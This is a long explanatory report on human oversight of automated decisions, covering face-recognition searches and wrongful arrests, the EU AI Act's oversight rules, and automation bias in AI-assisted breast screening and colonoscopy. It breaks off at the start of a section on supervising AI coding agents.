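In secondary search, the second screener sees only the bags that the first screener or the detector has flagged, so a bomb that both miss goes through. A second person could catch some of these misses, but would have to search every image again.

People may make less effort when they know a colleague will also check, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek (2024) tested this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, using simulated mammograms. Like baggage images, these have rare targets that can appear almost anywhere. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. Cymek recorded how long they searched and how much of each image they covered.

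In the first experiment, the second person did not see what the first had marked. Cymek found no sign that either of them made less effort. The pairs searched for longer, covered more of the images and found more targets than people working alone, but raised more false alarms.

In the second experiment, the second person saw the first person's marks and spent significantly less time searching. This did not noticeably reduce the number of targets they found, and they raised fewer false alarms than the first person. The pairs found more targets than people working alone. But the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss in detection.

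How much people slacken probably depends on how good they think their partner is. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time on it and missed more errors, but only if the first reviewer had been very reliable. If this also applies to machines, better detectors will make screeners search less carefully for the few bombs that the detectors miss.

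Like a detector's red frames, the marks that shortened the second person's search let someone check a few places quickly and give less attention to the rest of the image. As in a factory, an airport could hide the first screener's marks, or the detector's frames, until the second screener has made a decision. Cymek's results suggest that this would preserve the second search but probably send more harmless bags to be opened.

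## Face recognition searches: choosing from the machine's candidates

When someone uses face recognition to identify a stranger, the software may search ten million photographs and return only a few dozen. As in some factory inspection, the machine searches and a person decides, but the person sees almost none of the photographs the software rejected. A baggage screener, by contrast, can always search the parts of an image that the detector left unmarked.

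The user submits a "probe" image, such as a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a numerical code, compares it with the codes of all the photographs in a database, and ranks the photographs by similarity. The user then looks through the highest-ranked photographs, called the candidate list, and decides which, if any, shows the same person. Police search mugshots and driving licence photographs this way to find suspects. Passport offices do it to catch applicants who already hold a passport in another name.

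### Why the list fills with look-alikes

If the software leaves the right person off the list, the user can't choose them. Suppose that the database contains the right person in 80% of searches, that the software lists them in 90% of those, and that the user recognises them 70% of the time when they are listed. The search then succeeds about 50% of the time. A perfect user would raise this only to 72%, and couldn't tell which lists lacked the right person.

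The other problem is the size of the database. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search of ten million photographs will produce about ten false candidates. If the right person is also on the list, about one candidate in 11 is correct, and if they are not in the database, none is. Assuming that false matches occur independently, only about one search in 22,000 would produce no false candidates. An average of one false candidate in every ten searches would require a false match rate of one in 100 million, and a criterion that strict would also exclude some correct matches.

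Many systems return a list of fixed length, so the user always has someone to choose. The candidates are also the faces most similar to the searched photo among millions of people, which makes them harder to reject than faces picked at random. A user who always chooses the best likeness will name an innocent person whenever the right one is missing from the list.

### How well people choose

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists like those used at the Australian Passport Office. Each list showed an applicant's photograph above eight candidates that the software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. Half of the lists included one photograph of the applicant from an earlier application. Participants had to find that photograph or answer that it was not there.

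In the main experiment, they had 18 seconds for each list. The results were poor:

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, more than the students or the officers, though without catching any fraud.

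The passport officers averaged eight years of service and checked about 60 lists a day, but were no more accurate than the students. Accuracy was unrelated to length of service among both the officers and the examiners. Practice may teach people little without feedback, and an officer who passes a fraudulent application rarely finds out.

The examiners' advantage is harder to interpret. They had more training, but they also worked alongside other specialists and received feedback, and people who were naturally good at the task may have been more likely to stay in the job. The size of the advantage is also uncertain because there were only seven examiners. An earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), found that some officers were very accurate, but that accuracy was unrelated to experience or training. Individual scores in the 2015 experiment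 ranged from 20% to 85%, so testing people before giving them the job seems a safer way to improve results than relying on experience.

The examiners did better mainly because they chose the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as the other groups to answer "not there". In police work, avoiding wrong choices is more valuable than avoiding misses, because a wrong choice can put an innocent person in jail.

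Fraud is much rarer at work than in the experiment. White and colleagues cite an estimate of one fraudulent application in 400, so an officer who checks 60 lists a day would see one about every seven working days. An officer who wrongly chose a face on half of the other lists would accuse about 30 honest applicants a day. Officers presumably choose much less readily than that at work, and so miss more of the real frauds.

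### How a machine's verdict shifts the criterion

Software can also label two faces as a match or a non-match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how such labels affect people's judgement. Volunteers viewed 12 difficult pairs of faces and rated, on a seven-point scale, how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. Some saw no labels, while others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and were told that the label came from a computer or from another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so differences between the pairs could not explain any effect of the labels. The analysis covered 343 people.

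| Label | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels changed people's criterion, while the differences in sensitivity were small enough to be chance. People seem to have looked at the faces about as carefully as before, but they needed less resemblance to call a pair a match when it was labelled a match. Telling people to look harder might therefore do little to prevent the error.

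The volunteers gave the labels little weight. Their criterion shifted by 0.22, which would be about optimal if the labels were right 54% of the time and matching and non-matching pairs were equally common. Users of a real system would learn that its verdicts are usually right, so they would have reason to shift much further. If they did, the few false matches would be harder to catch.

Labels from a human had almost the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. The effect of human labels matters for any procedure in which a second person confirms the first person's choice.

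Harder conditions seem to increase the machine's influence. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the machine influenced people more when the faces were masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that people relied on the machine more when they had less time. The 2025 paper also describes experiments in which labels based on a real system's similarity scores made people more accurate than they were alone.

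Following the machine is often sensible when there are only two faces to compare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) reports that modern systems are often much better at comparing them than the average person, though people working with these systems still fall well short of the best possible joint performance. Even a system that is excellent at comparing two faces can produce mostly false candidates when it makes ten million comparisons.

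### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for stealing five watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that represented Williams, describes this in *Williams v. City of Detroit* as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest resulting from a false face recognition match. The court documents show how several people checked the match without discovering the mistake.

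The probe image was a dim still from a security camera, in which a baseball cap partly hid the thief's face. Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner with the Michigan State Police, ran the search in March 2019 and described it in the ACLU's *Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). Two algorithms each returned 243 photographs. Williams was ninth on one list and absent from the other, but Coulson did not act on his absence, and no protocol required her to. She compared facial features such as the nostrils, ears and lips, and found enough similarities to name Williams as an investigative lead. The FBI and a private company had trained her in facial comparison.

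A more senior colleague then reviewed the lead and agreed with it. Coulson had sent her only the lead report, without the candidate lists, so the reviewer could not see that one algorithm had left Williams out or how closely other candidates resembled the thief. She was in much the same position as Howard's volunteers when they saw a pair of faces labelled "same person".

The report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or grounds for arrest. The following account comes mainly from Williams's allegations in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). A detective put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security consultant who had never seen the thief in person. She had watched the same video and knew that face recognition had produced a match, and she picked Williams while holding a still from the video beside the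 photographs.

The consultant's choice of Williams from this line-up added little independent evidence that he was the thief. The software and Coulson had already selected him from a huge database because he resembled the man in the still, so another person comparing him with the same still was likely to see the resemblance too.

In requesting a warrant, the detective described a "hit" and an identification but did not disclose that the consultant was not an eyewitness. A sergeant with no investigative experience approved the request. The prosecutor's office and then a magistrate also approved it, though the detective had given neither of them the video. None of these checks established that Williams had been driving home from work outside Detroit at the time.

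Deadline Detroit's *'60 Minutes' Features Man Falsely Arrested by Detroit Police* reports that James Craig, then the city's police chief, blamed "a horrible investigation" and not the software. This is largely fair, since the software was supposed to supply candidates and even the report carried a warning against treating one as proof. But Craig also estimated that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone. A detective who believed that should have assumed Williams was probably innocent until other evidence connected him to the theft.

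Detroit later paid Williams $300,000. Its police now need three independent sign-offs before using a match in an investigation, and may treat the match only as a tip, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*. The tip-only rule seems more useful than the sign-off rule, because Williams's case already had many sign-offs.

Similar errors have continued elsewhere. By June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. One was that of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in North Dakota. Police in West Fargo ran the search, and a detective in neighbouring Fargo compared the bank's video with her driving licence and social media photographs before making her a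 suspect (Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma*, 2026). The detective's comparison again used one resemblance to check another. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that the Fargo detectives also did not know which system they were relying on, and wrongly assumed it was the state's.

Courts may force police to look for evidence beyond a match. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a false match. The judge ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio alleges that the department's policy already treated matches only as leads.

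### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition searches. Nobody may act on an identification from such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so police searches, which can lead to wrongful arrests, could be exempt.

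These obligations do not yet apply to the systems in question. In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerned quality management.

Experiments give limited support to the duty to keep people aware of automation bias. Skitka's briefing reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In a 2018 face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, people followed the machine's labels even when told to ignore them.

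The two-person rule is more promising, but how much it helps depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. Howard's volunteers accepted 25% of false matches labelled "same person". If two such people made unrelated errors, both would accept only about 6%, but both would also confirm only 52% of true matches, compared with 72% for one person. At the other extreme, a quarter of the false matches might be such close look-alikes that they fool everyone, and the second person would catch nothing. Software selects candidates for their similarity, so they are probably closer to this extreme than randomly chosen faces.

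The word "separately" is therefore important, but it is unclear from the article whether the second person may know what the first decided. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. Michigan's procedure in the Williams case might have satisfied a loose reading, since two trained employees of the state police looked at the photographs and agreed. On a stricter reading, the second person would receive the probe and the full list without being told the first person's choice. This would resemble the blinded inspection in Cymek's experiments, where the second person made no less effort. Even then, both people would judge the same blurry photograph, and neither would learn where the suspect had been.

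Regulators will also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily do this. A regulator can check for a stop button or a second signature much more easily than it can check whether the people involved would notice an error. White and colleagues suggested inserting known matches into candidate lists during routine work, much as airports project fake weapons into X-ray images. To detect the kind of error that led to Williams's arrest, the employer would also have to insert lists of close look-alikes that omit the right person, and count how often both reviewers choose someone anyway.

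## Breast cancer screening: readers working with AI

European breast screening programmes have long used a safeguard like the one the EU now wants for face recognition. In double reading, two radiologists independently examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) traces the practice to European guidelines. The work resembles baggage screening, but many missed cancers are found later, when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. Researchers can therefore count many of the misses in real work, so the evidence on AI is better here than for baggage or faces.

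### Double reading and five uses of AI

In Germany, two radiologists each read four images of a woman's breasts, two of each breast. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a "consensus conference", and the centre recalls the woman for further tests if the suspicion remains. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for about 460,000 women. Of every 1,000, about 118 had their images discussed at a conference, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. The procedure starts with the "either" rule from circuit-board inspection, then uses discussion to remove most of the false alarms.

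A second reader helps less than expected from calculations that assume two independent inspectors. Cymek describes mixed results from double reading. Some researchers found a small gain in cancers detected, some found none, and some found that extra false alarms outweighed the gain. Hiding the first reader's findings from the second led to marginally more detections and slightly more false alarms.

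AI can enter this procedure in at least five ways:

- In *marking*, the software highlights suspicious areas and the radiologist judges them.
- In *sorting*, it estimates how suspicious each woman's images are and sends the less suspicious ones to one reader and the rest to two.
- In *clearing*, it labels some images as normal. Radiologists can then read them quickly, or the programme can skip reading them.
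- In *warning*, it shows nothing until a radiologist has called the images normal. If it disagrees, it shows where it sees a problem and asks the radiologist to reconsider.
- In *replacing*, it takes the place of one of the two readers.

The most obvious way to save labour is to replace one of the two readers with AI. Eisemann and colleagues describe a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist and an AI system found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated the same arrangement with Google's system and past British mammograms. Reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care, and had to reset its threshold because the new images differed too much from the old ones.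 A threshold that suits one set of clinics may therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

In medical papers, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, not the sensitivity (d') of signal detection theory, and "specificity" means 100% minus the false alarm rate. The figures below are hit rates and false alarm rates.

### The older marking software

Marking software is much older than modern AI. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammograms in 1998, under the name computer-aided detection, and the federal Medicare programme began paying more for its use in 2002. Radiologists used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, and by 2008 they were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

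*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports one of the encouraging early tests, in which 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancers had appeared after a negative screening. With the software, their hit rate on these difficult cancers rose from 32% to 42%, but their false alarm rate also rose, from 17% to 24%. For the pooled readings, d' was 0.50 without the software and 0.51 with it, so the radiologists were hardly better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They had adopted a laxer criterion, which they could have done without the software.

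The largest US study of computer-aided detection software found no benefit in ordinary practice. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. The hit rate was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, and the false alarm rate was about 8.5% either way. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes two earlier US studies in which the software reduced overall accuracy or increased recalls without finding more cancers.

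Part of the difficulty is the number of false marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, for every 1,000 women screened, the software would at best lead radiologists to one cancer they would otherwise have missed, while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to dismiss all of the false marks and still act on the correct one. A baggage screener who sees 22 false alarms for each correct one has far fewer to dismiss.

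The software may also have made some radiologists worse at finding cancer. Among 107 who worked both with and without it, the hit rate was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis. These radiologists used the software at some clinics but not others, so differences between the clinics may have contributed to the gap.

In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues in Britain reported an experiment that suggested how such harm could arise. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with the software's output, and 19 others judged the same cases without it. Half of the cases had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. The readers with the software found fewer cancers, and the difference was greatest for the cancers the software had failed to mark. Because the two groups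 were made up of different people, some of the gap might reflect differences in ability.

Later experiments had similar results. *The message matters* describes an "over-reliance effect" in which correct marks reduce misses, but when the software marks nothing or marks the wrong place, people miss more cancers than they would without it. In Drury's terms, a missing mark could harm the search, if people look less at unmarked areas, or the decision, if they see the tumour but judge it harmless. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* also found evidence of harm to the decision. In one of its experiments, participants mistook cancers for benign masses more often when the software's mark was wrong.

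### Wrong suggestions and radiologists' experience

Newer systems can suggest a diagnosis as well as a place to look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond when such a suggestion is wrong. They told 27 radiologists that an AI system would rate each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which ratings from 1 to 5 indicate increasing suspicion of cancer, but the researchers had prepared the ratings themselves. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

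| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, they gave the wrong rating more than half of the time.

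The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. By a rough calculation from the table, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% correctly, the moderately experienced about 64% and the very experienced about 71%. Most participants would have scored higher by copying every suggestion, although they would have misrated all 12 mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong.

These figures overstate the harm to expect in a clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI's suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so some of the gap between 80% and 20% comes from right suggestions helping the radiologists. A wrong rating is also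 not always a missed cancer, since the radiologist may have rated a benign finding one step too high.

A small study of brain scans found a similar effect of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged scans with and without an AI system that sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the falsely marked scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times.

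### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

Experienced readers seem to be misled more easily when AI fails to mark a cancer than when it marks healthy tissue. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women for whom it had raised a false alarm.

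On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. On the cases where the AI raised a false alarm, their median false alarm rate also fell, from 79% to 61%. The system gave each mark a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose images the AI marked in three places, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers would have recalled her when reading alone, but only two would have when reading with the AI.

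Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to reduced search. On these cases, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss of almost half of the hits, unless the lost fixations were the ones needed to detect the cancers.

A stricter criterion could account for more of the loss, and for the fall in false alarms. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) provides some support for this explanation. Radiologists read old screening cases, half of which had cancer. When the hospital first screened these women, at the usual low prevalence, its readers had found 61% of the cancers. In the test, radiologists without AI found 81% but recalled 33% of the healthy women. With an AI system set for ordinary screening, they found 75% and recalled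 14%. Their d' rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, and their criterion became stricter.

Two-thirds of the cases in the experiment by Taib and colleagues had cancer, so those readers may also have begun with an unusually lax criterion, which the AI then corrected. They all read without AI first, so the order may have affected the results. The experiment is still good reason for concern, because the readers were experienced and the AI was a real product, but we can't estimate from it how many more cancers a screening programme would miss with AI.

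Other reader studies are more favourable. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes a 2025 eye-tracking study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate overall with AI, though their average hit rate, false alarm rate and reading time showed no clear difference. With AI, they looked longer at areas that contained tumours and, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, less at the rest of the breast. Whether this shift in attention helps or harms depends on whether the AI marks the right area. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* mentions another 2026 study, published a week after that of Taib and colleagues, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists.

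### The Swedish randomized trial

Reader studies can show how people respond to errors, but finding out whether AI does more good than harm requires a trial in a working programme. The strongest such trial is MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI sorted the images by whether they needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sánchez gives the detection and workload figures from earlier reports on the trial.

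| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The reading workload was 44% lower with AI, both in the interim analysis of 80,000 women and in the full trial. If workload means the number of readings, nearly nine in ten women must have had one reader instead of two. The trial therefore mostly compared one radiologist using AI with two working without it.

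Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last screening. They are the best evidence of what the readers missed. If the AI had led radiologists to overlook many cancers it did not mark, some of those should have appeared as interval cancers.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to count an increase of up to 20% as "non-inferior", and the upper end of the interval falls just within that limit. This is good evidence that the AI did not make interval cancers much more common, but it does not show that the AI reduced them. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* nevertheless reported a 12% reduction as a finding.

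The hit rate is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it can rise because screening finds more cancers, even if no fewer appear later. With about 53,000 women in each group, AI-supported screening found about 74 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused any harm. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

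The hit rate rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, which is some evidence against overdiagnosis as the main explanation. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), though Gommers and colleagues report this comparison only descriptively. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis directly or test whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

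### Warnings and cleared cases in Germany

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was larger but did not assign women at random. It covered 12 screening sites and 119 radiologists from July 2021 to February 2023. The AI labelled 57% of examinations as normal and could warn radiologists about the most suspicious 1.5%. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI's viewing software for each examination, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers did.

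After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the comparison group.

The warnings seem to account for much of this gain. They appeared on 2,233 examinations that readers had just called normal. Readers changed their minds on 1,077 of these, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly too strong, because the second reader might have found some of them. But 204 cancers is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, most of the difference of 1.0 per 1,000.

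Warnings appeared on fewer than 1% of examinations, and about one warning in 11 led to the discovery of a cancer, a far better rate than the older software's. Readers therefore had good reason to take each warning seriously, and they spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with one. They still rejected more than half of the warnings. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of the women whose warnings were rejected had cancer, and planned to find out over two to three years of follow-up.

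Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with a "normal" label and 30 seconds on those with neither a label nor a warning. Under Drury's stopping model, it makes sense to read the examinations labelled "normal" faster, because cancer is much rarer among them. Radiologists with AI still found 20 cancers among these examinations, so they did not simply accept the label.

But readers may have accepted the AI's "normal" label too often. The AI also classified the comparison group's examinations, but the readers in that group were not using the software that displayed its results. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the AI labeled normal, or 23 per 100,000. Readers in the AI group found 20 among 154,891, or 13 per 100,000. At the comparison group's rate, they would have found about 36. These figures are unadjusted, so the gap of 16 cancers could be due to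 chance or to differences between the groups, but it is also what one would expect if the "normal" label made readers slightly less careful.

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would happen if nobody read the examinations labelled normal. The number of readings would fall by 57% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI. By this estimate, radiologists found very few cancers by reading these examinations, which made up more than half of the total, but the 20 they did find would be missed.

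The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists could see the "normal" label before they chose which software to use. Some read all the cases labelled normal with the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This left the comparison group with a larger share of the difficult cases, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan.

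They corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall into either group, given who read them and how the AI had classified them. Before the correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers found and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the comparison group. The correction more than doubled the AI group's gain in detection and changed its recall rate from higher than the comparison group's to slightly lower.

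Several other methods of adjustment gave similar results, and a test with a sham intervention found almost no effect, as it should. The gain in detection is therefore fairly credible, especially since the Swedish trial also found one, but the conclusion about recalls depends heavily on the adjustment. The results also call for caution because Vara, the company that makes the system, employed some of the researchers. More than half of the extra cancers were still confined to the milk ducts, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern than in the Swedish trial.

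### How good results can coexist with automation bias

The reader studies and the trials conflict less than they seem to, because automation bias leads readers to miss cancers only when the AI is wrong, while a trial measures the total effect of using AI across all cases.

Suppose a radiologist working alone would find 80% of the cancers that an AI system marks and 50% of those it leaves unmarked, which tend to be harder to find. Seeing the AI's marks raises detection of the marked cancers to 90%, but the absence of a mark lowers detection of the unmarked ones to 25%. These numbers are invented, though the drop for unmarked cancers is close to what Taib and colleagues found. The table shows how many of 100 cancers the radiologist would find.

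| | AI marks 60 of 100 cancers | AI marks 90 of 100 cancers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Radiologist alone | 68 | 77 |
| Radiologist with AI | 64 | 83.5 |

The radiologist is equally biased in both columns, but the AI is harmful in the first and helpful in the second. The AI breaks even when it marks about 71 cancers. The older software marked only 16 of 31 cancers in the early test, and Taib and colleagues deliberately chose a set in which the AI had found 26 of 40. A programme whose AI marks nearly all cancers can therefore report excellent results while its radiologists miss most of the few the AI leaves unmarked.

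These misses are also hard to see in practice. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* notes that a clinical trial can't count them unless the cancer shows up later, whereas a test set contains cancers researchers already know about. Good trial results also apply only to the AI as it was during the trial, and a new X-ray machine or a software update could lower its hit rate. In an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Paola Clauser therefore recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of its own cases.

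A warning that appears only after the radiologist has decided can't distract them during the search, so it preserves an independent first reading. Pesapane similarly advises trainees to form their own view before opening the AI's output. The "normal" label in PRAIM makes the first reading less independent, because it appears in the case list before the radiologist opens the images. Over time, radiologists could still become less careful if they came to count on warnings to correct them. Eisemann and colleagues note that their data came from an early period, when radiologists were still learning to use the system.

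### Colonoscopy after doctors grow used to AI

None of these studies shows how well radiologists would read without AI after years of using it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. AI that marks possible growths on the live video clearly raises this rate while it is on. Sánchez describes two randomized trials in which it raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%.

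Sánchez recounts a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI into routine work. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after it, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

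This looks like the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge, but there are other possible explanations. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a seasonal change or another trend could have caused the drop. Once the centres could choose whether to use AI, the patients examined without it may also have differed from those examined before AI was introduced. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a lower rate, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

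Even if exposure to AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for experienced people to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively when there were none, a habit they could perhaps correct within days. A study that followed the doctors for longer, or tracked their eyes, could help to distinguish lost skill from a change in habit.

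A loss of this size would not by itself be a reason to stop using AI. If AI raises the detection rate by 9 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, patients are better off overall as long as doctors use it in more than 40% of examinations. The loss would matter more to a hospital whose system failed, or to patients of a doctor who moved to a clinic without one.

Sánchez suggests that hospitals regularly measure how well their doctors perform without AI, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how large these checks would need to be. By a standard calculation, a hospital would need about 820 examinations without AI in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each over both periods combined, so such a check could work for a large department but not for an individual doctor.

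A fall in readers' hit rate without AI would be even harder to detect in breast screening, because cancers are so rare. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% would take about 290 cancers in each period. At the cancer rate in MASAI's comparison group, that would mean screening about 43,000 women without AI in each period. Testing readers on a set of known cancers would be far quicker, but the radiologists in the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues recalled women much more readily in a test than they had at work.

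## AI coding agents: approving actions and reviewing results

Unlike radiologists, who check an AI's opinion of an image, programmers who use AI coding agents have to check work the agent has done, and may have only seconds to decide whether to allow an irreversible action. Much of the evidence on how people supervise these agents comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and concerns the coding agent it sells, Claude Code. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

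### Four points at which a person can supervise

The programmer gives the agent a goal, such as fixing a fault in a shop's refund page. The agent reads the relevant files, changes the code, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass or it gets stuck. It does much of this through shell commands, short text instructions that can do anything from listing files to deleting a database. The programmer can supervise at four points:

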